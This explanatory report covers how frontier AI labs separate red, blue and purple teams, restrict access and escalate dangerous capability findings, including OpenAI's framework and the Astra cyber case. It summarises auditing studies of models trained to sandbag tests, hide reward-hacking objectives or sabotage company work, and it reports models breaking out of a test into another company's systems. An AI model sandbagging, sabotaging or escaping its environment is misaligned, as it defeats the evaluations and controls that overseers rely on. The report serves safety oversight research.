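# Internal access controls in frontier AI labs: separate red, blue and purple teams and mandatory breakthrough reporting

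## Teams, access limits and breakthrough reports: the basic ideas

Frontier labs, also called frontier developers, are the handful of companies that train the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Internal access controls are a company's rules for which of its own employees may use, copy or even know about a given model. Reporting rules specify whom an employee must tell when a model seems to have gained a dangerous ability. Armies, banks and software firms have long assigned one group of staff to attack what another group defends. They have also long practised compartmentalisation, which means limiting information to the people who need it for a particular job.

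AI companies have unusual things to protect, though. A trained model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The company also holds versions of the model without safeguards, knows training methods that its rivals would pay for, and tends to be the first to learn that a model can, say, break into real computer systems. A leak or theft becomes much more likely if too many employees have access to all this, but if too few do, employees who might have objected to a release never learn of the reasons to object.

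### Red, blue and purple

CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the colours to war games in which American planners pitted blue teams against red teams that played the enemy. Computer security later adopted the terms (CSET, 2025). NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team in its glossary as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". The team's purpose is to improve the security of the organisation it attacks by showing what a successful attack does and which defences work.

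NIST's *blue team* entry gives two meanings. In one, the blue team defends the organisation's systems over a long period and under realistic conditions, while a neutral "white team" referees. In the other, a blue team reviews the network of a customer who wants an independent opinion, often before any red team arrives. Unlike a defender, a reviewer is supposed to have no stake in the defences looking good. AI companies need both people who build and run the filters, monitoring and security around a model and people who audit a model for hidden faults, and "blue team" can mean either group.

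Practitioners disagree about whether "purple" names a group of people or an activity that two groups do together. European financial regulation takes the latter view. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) covers mock attacks on banks and other financial firms. The red team first attacks in secret for at least twelve weeks. No more than ten weeks after that phase ends, attackers and defenders meet for a purple exercise on jointly chosen topics, such as the weaknesses the attack exposed or attacks that were not tried. Joint work during the secret phase is a last resort, for example when the defenders have detected so much of the attack that no secrecy remains, and the test manager must approve it. The European Union (2025) likewise defines purple teaming in regulation as a collaborative testing activity, and defines the blue team as staff who do not know about the test.

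The security writer Daniel Miessler agrees that purple is a function and sees no need for a permanent extra team. *What is Purple Teaming?*, from the security vendor Rapid7, instead defines a purple team as a group of professionals who do the jobs of both the red and blue teams and carry information between them. The *Purple Team Exercise Framework* describes how organisations begin with a single exercise, schedule more, and in some cases end up with a dedicated team.

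Members of a standing purple team see both the attackers' and the defenders' material all year round, which undoes much of the separation between the red and blue teams. A purple team exercise lasts for a limited time and begins only after the secret phase has produced its findings. A company that wants to keep its red and blue teams separate therefore has good reason to prefer the exercise.

AI developers use these terms more loosely. An AI red team usually tries to make a model produce outputs that it should refuse, but CSET notes that people often use the same term for capability elicitation, which means drawing out whatever a model can do. For example, getting a released chatbot to give instructions for a poison tests its safeguards, while checking whether a version without safeguards knows instructions that would work tests what the model can do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025)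 argues that AI red teaming is best treated as a branch of cyber red teaming, the older discipline, partly because AI red teams would then also test the ordinary software around a model.

The companies' own descriptions are just as mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page says the team stress-tests models to learn the full extent of their abilities and also prototypes defences, which is blue work by most definitions. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), a recruiting post by a team member, places the team in both the policy and research organisations. OpenAI divides the work among several groups. Its *Red Team Specialist* advert places a cyber red-teamer in the Intelligence and Investigations group to examine how its models could help real attackers. Its *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* advert is for the Preparedness team, which both measures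 dangerous abilities and keeps the safeguards against them on track. A third advert, *Security Engineer*, seeks someone to run "red and purple team operations" to strengthen the company's security, which treats purple teaming as an activity. Meta used the word as a brand name. Its *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) launched a set of open tools called Purple Llama and described purple teaming as a collaborative approach that combines red and blue responsibilities.

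Job adverts are weak evidence of who has access to what day to day, but they suggest that developers have parts of a three-team arrangement, often with the same people doing the work of more than one team. *Organization Matters* (2025) found the same overlap between red and blue duties in its interviews.

### Why keep people apart

One reason to limit internal access is the risk of theft. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than twenty industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. The paper also calls for vetting personnel with access to sensitive AI capabilities, and argues that no single company can hold off a nation-state. Several of its writers disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, so a reader might discount the exact ranking,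 but the underlying concern doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's job advert *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* shows that the company already recruits specifically for insider threats.

Another reason is that a personal stake can bias judgement. Someone who has spent a year on a model, and whose standing depends on its launch, shouldn't be the only person who decides whether its test results are alarming. This principle is called separation of duties, and it applies even when everyone is honest. Test results are often ambiguous, and a person who wants to ship will tend to interpret them favourably, or pick tests that were unlikely to produce a bad result. In the European bank tests, a test manager who is neither attacker nor defender can invalidate the exercise if the parties have not followed the rules.

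A simpler problem is spoiled tests. If a model has trained on a test's questions, it can score well from memory, and the score is then a poor measure of its abilities. Safety tests can fail in the same way. If developers train a model to refuse the exact prompts that the red team used last month, it will pass this month, but a reworded prompt may still get through. This can happen without cheating, since a test set in a shared folder can end up in the training data by accident. The European rule that defenders must not know about a mock attack serves a similar purpose, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested.

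These reasons call for different barriers, and a barrier that protects secrecy can impair judgement. Suppose a company discovers a training method that makes a model far better at computer tasks lasting many hours. It restricts knowledge of the method to the thirty people on the project, which is sensible if the worry is theft. The evaluators are not among the thirty. They run their usual tests of short tasks on the finished model, and it looks much like its predecessor. Nobody suggests letting it work for two days with a full set of tools, because explaining why would reveal the secret. The evaluators are still formally independent, but they don't know what to look for. If the project's leader controls the list of thirty, the person who most wants to launch also decides who knows enough to object.

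The obvious fix is to tell some evaluators about the secret project, bind them to the same duties of confidentiality, and have someone outside the project choose them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, recommends something close to this. It proposes tiered access to powerful internal systems, based on need and possibly security clearance, and recommends that developers share critical information about those systems with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

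### What a company can restrict

Model weights are the most obvious thing to restrict, but running a model and copying it are separate permissions, and most jobs only require running it. Models without safeguards pose a different risk, since an employee can misuse one without stealing anything. Training methods are easy for staff to memorize and take elsewhere. Test sets lose their value once the wrong people see them. Monitoring logs record what staff, users and models have done, so they contain both private material and evidence that an investigator would want. Companies rarely think of staff chats and meeting notes as a safety asset, but these may contain the only early warning that a model did something odd.

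A division of access might look like the table below. It is an illustration and describes no actual company.

| Material | Red team | Blue team | Joint purple exercise | Staff who train the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | May run, not copy | Guards them; auditors may run, not copy | No | A named few |
| Safeguard-free model | Yes | Auditors only | For the session | On request |
| Training methods | Enough to know what to test | Auditors, in full | No | Yes |
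| Test sets | Yes | After the test | Failed items only | No |
| Monitoring logs | After the test | Yes | Logs of the test | Own project only |
| Staff discussions of risk | Yes | Yes | Where relevant | Own project only |

The hardest entry to apply is "enough to know what to test", because someone has to decide how much is enough. In the invented case above, whoever decided got it wrong.

### Thresholds, and danger before release

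Developers set their standards for what counts as an alarming test result in a safety framework, a published policy that covers which abilities they watch for, what safeguards they will add and who decides. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises to act.

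OpenAI's framework illustrates how these work. For biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At High, the company must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model, and suitable security while it develops it. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

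The clause about development matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, so a model that employees use counts as deployed even if the public has never heard of it. They argue that the most advanced systems will exist inside the companies first, perhaps with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public product would have. They also expect competition to push companies towards keeping their best models for themselves. The most valuable use for such a system is AI research. In their worst case, a system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend (known as scheming) and gathers access and resources through the research that its developers give it to do.

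Much of this is an argument from incentives, and Stix and colleagues concede that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally. But there is reason to check models early even if one thinks scheming is far-fetched. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and an employee can misuse a model that has no safeguards on the day its training ends, so a company that checks models against its thresholds only at release has already run those risks.

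### What a duty to report contains

A breakthrough report is a mandatory notice that a model or method may have gained a high-risk ability. Staff send it when they suspect the gain, before anyone has confirmed it, whereas thresholds govern what a company does once it agrees that a model has crossed a line. In another invented example, any employee who suspects that a model can break into well-defended systems unaided must tell the head of safety and a board member within 24 hours, and nobody may widen access to the model until both have replied.

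That rule has five parts, and leaving any of them vague can sink it.

The *trigger* is what sets off the duty, here a suspicion. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, requires the company's safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. That is reasonable for safeguards but late for a warning, since staff can argue for weeks over whether a test demonstrated anything. CSET makes a related point that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't rule one out. Waiting for certainty may therefore mean waiting indefinitely. The drawback of using suspicion as the trigger is false alarms, which people stop reading once they receive enough of them.

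The *person obliged* is whoever would break the rule by not reporting. If the duty falls on "the company", each employee can assume that a colleague has made the report.

The *recipient* needs the authority to act and, ideally, no stake in the launch. A report that goes only to the project's own manager may go no further. If the project is secret, the right recipient may not have clearance for it, so the rule must state clearly that sending the report does not breach confidentiality.

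The *deadline* depends on when the clock starts. A 24-hour limit is fast if it runs from first suspicion, but if it runs from confirmation, the report could come three months after somebody first noticed the possible breakthrough.

A reporting rule needs a *consequence* so that reports lead to action. The consequence covers what must follow a report, such as a pause or new tests, and what happens to someone who should have reported and didn't.

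An incident report has the same five parts as a breakthrough report, but it covers an event, such as someone stealing the weights or a model breaking into a system. A capability gain may involve no event beyond a surprising test score. The evidence is less conclusive and no victim will complain, so reporting a capability gain is much easier to put off.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) shows what a capability report can contain. The company described "early warning" signs that its models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, while remaining below the thresholds at which it would see substantially elevated risks to national security. The post covered a year of work across four model releases, which is far too slow for a warning that someone needs to act on. Still,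 Anthropic disclosed these gains before they reached those thresholds, and a law that required only incident reports would not have compelled it to do so, because no incident had occurred.

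## Studies of red and blue teams: interviews and an auditing exercise

The case for separating red and blue teams rests mostly on principle, and there is little evidence on how separation works inside AI companies. That evidence comes from interviews with testers and from auditing exercises, in which one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it. In interviews, testers can describe what managers do with bad news, but not how many faults they themselves missed. Researchers can count the missed faults in an auditing exercise, but no product launch depends on the result.

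### What red-teamers told interviewers

For *Organization Matters*, three researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems, study such attacks or work closely with people who do. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first recruits to introduce them to others. Ten worked for technology companies, including two contractors who red-team other firms' systems. Five were university researchers, and the other two had ties to both universities and government. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

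Almost all of this work concerned harmful content. Participants worked on racial and religious bias, online shopping, school education and a therapy chatbot, among other things. The researchers excluded two people who red-teamed AI in textile factories because the risk there was defective cloth, not harm to users. The paper names no employers, so readers cannot tell whether any participant worked for a leading developer. Testing a shopping assistant also differs greatly from testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

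In several of the organisations, individual employees had both red and blue duties. One safety researcher described a day in which he reads up on new threats, plans tests with colleagues, attacks the system, and then writes a report suggesting fixes for other departments. An engineer at a fashion company said that her team divides up the targets, attacks them and works out where and how to repair the faults. The paper attributes this overlap to tight resources and to the constant changes both teams have to make because of generative AI. Combining the roles is probably efficient, but testers who also have to propose repairs may start to favour faults that are easy to fix.

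Closeness to the defenders contributes to what the paper calls *organisational inertia*, in which a red team finds few risks in an unsafe system because its surroundings discourage hard scrutiny. A university researcher explained that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and walk into the defenders' traps. An outside risk expert met another form of inertia when his manager told the team to invent new attacks, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. The team can't check that assumption without retrying the old attacks.

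This complicates the case for briefing evaluators on secret methods. The evaluators in the invented thirty-person project knew too little about the training, but the university researcher worries that testers who know a lot about it will test only what the developers already thought of. A company could brief some testers fully, tell others nothing and compare what they find. *Organization Matters* suggests involving people from outside the organisation, who bring fresh ideas about what to attack.

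*Organisational resistance* means that a company refuses or delays a change that the red team's findings call for. Late testing is a major reason for it. Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One contractor recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

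Another contractor had attacked a weather-prediction system. His team first generated fake disaster reports with some entertaining touches, which managers thought might work as social media promotion. The team also got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The defenders couldn't fix this because the weakness lay in the system's architecture. The managers were furious and eventually ordered the attacks to stop. This is the contractor's own account, and his managers might describe the dispute differently.

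The third term, *organisational mediocracy* (the paper's spelling), describes a company that accepts the findings but fixes only the worst cases, which is enough to keep regulators away. An engineer at an e-commerce firm said that her company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". Checklists encourage this attitude. The risk expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people each monitored a different set of keywords and discussed only their assigned words. This was a form of compartmentalisation, though not for secrecy. Each tester knew about a quarter of the list, and none of them was responsible for identifying what it left out.

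Red teams also tended to be smaller and more junior than blue teams. On one government project, six junior red-teamers tested the work of seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. If such organizations required any employee to report a suspected breakthrough, the duty would often fall on the people with the least standing to press their concerns. Two university researchers in the study said that red-teamers like them report findings directly to regulators, which people in industry largely avoid.

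It is hard to judge how much of this applies to OpenAI or Anthropic. Recruiting through introductions tends to produce people who know each other, and two participants gave the same speciality and team size, so they may well have been colleagues. Nearly everyone spoke from the red side, and people whose findings met resistance have more reason to talk about it. Still, the resistance arises because testing comes late, rework is expensive and managers have deadlines, and these conditions are not peculiar to Chinese consumer apps. The study is most useful as a list of ways red teaming can fail, but it doesn't show how often each one happens.

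### Who gets to test, and on what terms

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied people further from the developers. Their study draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events, including a large one at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. It is a joint project of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that helped host the DEF CON event, so some of the researchers were studying work their own organisation had taken part in.

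Most of the exercises they describe follow the same steps. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system and invite them to provoke bad behaviour, usually by typing prompts. Somebody then analyses the results to fix the model and test later ones. People who had done red teaming in other fields complained that this approach leaves out much of what those fields had learned. Military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system, because routine human practices often contribute to failures. Singh and colleagues cite research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle.

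The public events brought in people whom a company's own red team would probably lack, such as community-college students and local election officials. But they could test only existing systems and had no say in those still under development. An industry practitioner who helped organise one public competition argued that a broad range of people needs to keep defining safety. Singh and colleagues want organisations to answer for what they do with the findings. The interviews from China suggest this matters because even a paid tester inside the company can find a serious fault and see nothing done about it.

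Outside testers also see only what the developer decides to show them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the kinds of access OpenAI could give them at the time. An early version without safeguards can reveal new abilities in time to influence later training, but it is harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. The released product has every safeguard in place, but the public already has access to it. Internal teams usually make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the model's development and see the early results. They may also have to do the testing themselves where intellectual property or legal constraints keep outsiders away. These trade-offs are sensible and drawn from experience, but measuring the value of a given level of access requires someone to know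 in advance what there is to find.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing exercise and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. A red team trained a model to pursue an aim and conceal it. The aim involved reward hacking, or getting good scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four blue teams, which did not all have the same access, then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

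Four teams are too few to settle how much access matters. Auditors differ in skill, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) makes both points and calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. The company therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which can start afresh on each attempt. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts and often fixed on an early guess. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

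The tools key to winning were interpretability methods, which read a model's internal activity, and a search through the model's training data. An ordinary customer has neither, and a company worried about theft has reason to withhold both from most of its staff. Anthropic developed the agents on the same puzzle it used to score them, so they may do worse elsewhere. It also warns that they sometimes struggle where a person wouldn't, such as in keeping track of a long investigation. The result is therefore only rough evidence of what human auditors need.

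Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test to compare tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

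| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of another automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus special prompting, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus special prompting, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus an attempt to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

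Special prompting means prompting the model in ways a chat window doesn't allow, such as writing the opening words of its reply. A company could let its auditors do this without giving them the weights. However, access alone did not raise the agent's success rate. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, it never used the option. The success rate rose only when a second model invented varied prompts.

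Tools that read or change a model's internal activity require deeper access and gave mixed results. On the easiest models to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The honesty tool hurt the agent's performance because models under its influence often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found similarly mixed results in models with planted biases in clinical reasoning. All three internal methods in that study helped an auditing agent uncover racial bias, but one of them made the agent less successful at uncovering age bias.

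Auditors may still need deep access. The AuditBench tools did not include a search through training data, one of the two tools that had mattered in Anthropic's earlier auditing exercise. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger agent or an experienced person might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than the more diffuse faults that arise in ordinary training. The results are, however, evidence against assuming that an audit is thorough because a company has given its auditors many permissions.

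### A stricter game, and a wrong verdict

Human teams played a harder version in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during tests, which would defeat any system of thresholds that relies on test scores. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into a red team and a blue team of three or four people each, with a referee. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. It also gave some models harmless quirks that might raise false alarms.

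The separation was much stricter than anything described in the interviews. The blue team was not allowed to know how the red team had trained the models, or to try to work out which existing models they came from. Any member who thought they had learned something by accident had to disclose it. The teams also played a trial game beforehand, partly to check for leaks. To win, the blue team had to identify the two sandbagging models and the three harmless ones, with evidence that the referee found clear enough.

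In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, question the models and use simple deception detectors based on the models' internal activity, but it could not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models as probable sandbaggers and said it was confident that only one model was fit to deploy, but that model was sandbagging.

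In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. If a model's scores jump after a single worked example, it may already have had the ability. The team now caught the sandbagger it had recommended for deployment and cleared one of the harmless models. But it was no longer confident that the model it had caught earlier was sandbagging, so its final score was two out of five.

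Being allowed to train the models therefore let the blue team correct its worst mistake, though the team also had more time, which may explain part of the improvement. It ran out of time before it could train one of the models. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on the right task would probably have exposed the second sandbagger too, but they stress that this is weaker evidence because they already knew the answers. Relying on the detectors would have given the blue team somewhat better verdicts in the first phase, but the team didn't trust them enough.

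Besides settling who may run or copy a model, access rules may therefore need to let auditors train a copy under supervision. In this game, training was the blue team's most effective detection method, and training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training also sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a jump in scores is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging.

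In the first phase, the blue team put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the harmless models. False alarms like these would matter a great deal in a company. A product manager, a role the exercise did not include, could easily cite three such mistakes as a reason to ignore the audit team's next warning, which might be correct.

### When the summary loses the warning

Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, using the settings Anthropic would use for a real release, and wrote a report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role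 in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

The automated agent on its own identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found the evidence on the other two, and the notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage. But the agent lost these warnings when it combined thousands of conversations into average scores and an overall summary, because the models also misbehaved in many vaguer ways. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

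An executive deciding on a release is likely to get the summary rather than thousands of conversations. In this test, someone who read only the summaries would have missed two out of three saboteurs, even though nobody had withheld anything. A reporting rule can guard against that by sending the recipient the worst individual examples along with the overall assessment, and by giving them or someone they trust access to the original records.

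Treutlein and colleagues tested only the easy case of a saboteur that doesn't try to hide. The sabotage also spread to some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find. Bowman concluded that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs, and because this was an exercise, nobody tried to change his mind. In contrast, managers told the contractor who paused the weather sensors to stop, although he too had clear evidence of a serious fault.

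## OpenAI: restricted projects, safety review and the Astra escalation

OpenAI published a procedure for escalating worrying test results and has since rewritten it. The company had to handle such a result in August 2026, when tests suggested that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help.

### The 2023 trigger

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents. The framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for methods that get more out of the same hardware.

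Under this rule, discovering a much better training method was reason enough to test, even without an alarming score or a planned release. But someone still had to decide whether the method was a "major" breakthrough, which is easier to dispute than whether compute has doubled, and that decision would often have fallen to the people who invented the method.

MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, described the rest of the process at the time. The Preparedness team scored each model in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and its reports were the basis for recommendations to a Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership. Leadership then made a decision, which the board could veto. OpenAI could not release a model that scored above "medium" with safeguards in place, and could not continue developing one that scored above "high".

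### What changed in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the breakthrough trigger. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already covers the risk. That includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any system for internal use that substantially advances the frontier, and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. If forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, the company will choose a point during development at which to apply the framework. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

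The new version's change log lists twelve items but omits the removal of the old triggers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) hints at a reason for dropping the compute trigger. Advances in reasoning had let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and a trigger tied to training compute could miss those gains. That doesn't explain why OpenAI also dropped the trigger for algorithmic breakthroughs, since the reasoning methods were themselves such a breakthrough.

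In the earlier hypothetical, a company kept a new training method secret among thirty people. The 2023 rule would have required an evaluation because of the method itself. Under the 2025 rule, someone must first judge that a deployment might plausibly cross a threshold, and the thirty people who know about the method are best placed to judge that. The clause about unexpectedly capable updates helps only if someone has already noticed the unexpected capability.

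The recipients stayed much the same, but the second version describes their powers in more detail. The advisory group receives a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to read them. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a slower investigation by experts. If the model has crossed one, the group also assesses a Safeguards Report and recommends what to do to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate.

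Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can act without the group, since under the framework the group has no ability to "filibuster". The advisers are therefore not independent of the executive who decides whether to launch the model, though they may well be independent of the team that built it.

The only check outside that chain of command comes from the board and its Safety and Security Committee. The board created the committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to assess the company's safeguards (Alger, 2024, *OpenAI Board establishes Safety and Security Committee*). Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or impose a different one. But the framework doesn't require anyone to bring a particular finding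 to either body, so the board may never use that power unless the committee knows enough to ask.

The release decision now depends more on judgement. The change log calls it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, and OpenAI instead assesses how well each safeguard works. Advisers then decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is probably better science, since a model that refuses a test question hasn't lost the ability to answer it, but it also gives people who want to release the model more room to argue for doing so.

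The company can ask the advisory group to fast-track a report in urgent cases, but the framework doesn't specify a number of hours. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the policy, or request a summary of test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Neither right requires employees to report a breakthrough. An engineer who sees a surprising test score has not witnessed a breach, and may not know that they can request a summary.

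The 2025 version also gives less priority to the safety drills OpenAI promised in 2023, in favour of continuous red-teaming of its safeguards. Red-teaming a filter can show whether it holds, but not whether a warning reaches the chief executive in time, which a drill could have tested.

### "Read in" to a project

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened internal secrecy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* gives a second-hand account of the system, known as information tenting. Only people formally "read in" to a project, even among senior staff, could see its material or discuss it. The article's example is o1, a 2024 reasoning model codenamed Strawberry. OpenAI developed sensitive projects like this one in isolated, offline environments. The system frustrated some teams and slowed their work together.

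The stated purpose was to prevent theft. City AM links the crackdown to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training its model to imitate the answers of OpenAI's models. Tenting does little against distillation, because a rival can collect answers through ordinary accounts. It makes more sense against an employee who takes a training method to a competitor. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it was not responding to any specific breach, and work on the policy does seem to have begun before DeepSeek's release. After the board committee's first review in 2024, OpenAI said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation". The same announcement promised the full board periodic briefings on safety and security.

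Much less is known about how tenting affected safety staff. City AM doesn't say whether the frustrated teams included evaluators, or when OpenAI briefed evaluators on Strawberry. The 2025 framework lists need-to-know access and separation of duties among its security controls, but these cover access to systems and data and don't determine who evaluates a model. Somebody outside the project presumably has to know about it by the time the advisory group reads a Capabilities Report, which could be a few weeks before release. The framework has no rule giving evaluators access at the start of a project.

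Strawberry illustrates why the timing matters. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and the model did better when it had longer to think. An evaluator who knew only that there was a new model might have given it the same time as the old one and underestimated it. There is no evidence that this happened, but a company that relies on tenting needs a way to prevent such mistakes, and the 2023 trigger would have been one.

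### Astra, from suspicion to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human guidance, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on internal tests "over the past few days" and expert assessments.

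The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model weights. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

OpenAI's 18 August update, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold and that the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to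 tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company later described the pause as a response to an attack in July, when other OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so the pause should not be attributed to the Astra finding alone. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

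The confirmation came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

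The same post declared Astra safe enough to release, and OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September. The most advanced cyber abilities went at first to a small group of testers. Set against the five parts of a reporting duty, the case looks like this:

| Part of the duty | The April 2025 framework | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A deployment that might plausibly cross a threshold | Early test results that left Critical possible |
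| Person obliged | No named employee or role | Not public |
| Recipient | The advisory group, then the chief executive or a delegate | The public, plus government agencies and safety organisations as testers |
| Deadline | None, though a fast track exists | A few days from tests to conclusion, then about a day to the public notice |
| Consequence | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | A pause on non-compliant work, more monitoring, a delayed release |

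The trigger worked well. OpenAI acted 25 days before it confirmed the level, while Astra was still in training and internal use. If it had waited for confirmation, the stricter controls would have started when it announced the release. The framework partly supported acting early, because it requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical.

The public record is weakest on who received the escalation. None of the three posts mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. Both may have been closely involved, but outsiders can't tell whether the group recommended release, the committee looked at the decision, or anyone objected. The posts also don't identify who first suspected something, so there is no way to know how long the suspicion took to reach senior staff. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New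 York Times* story republished by DT Next, reports that when two employees warned executives earlier in the year about poor monitoring during tests, the executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

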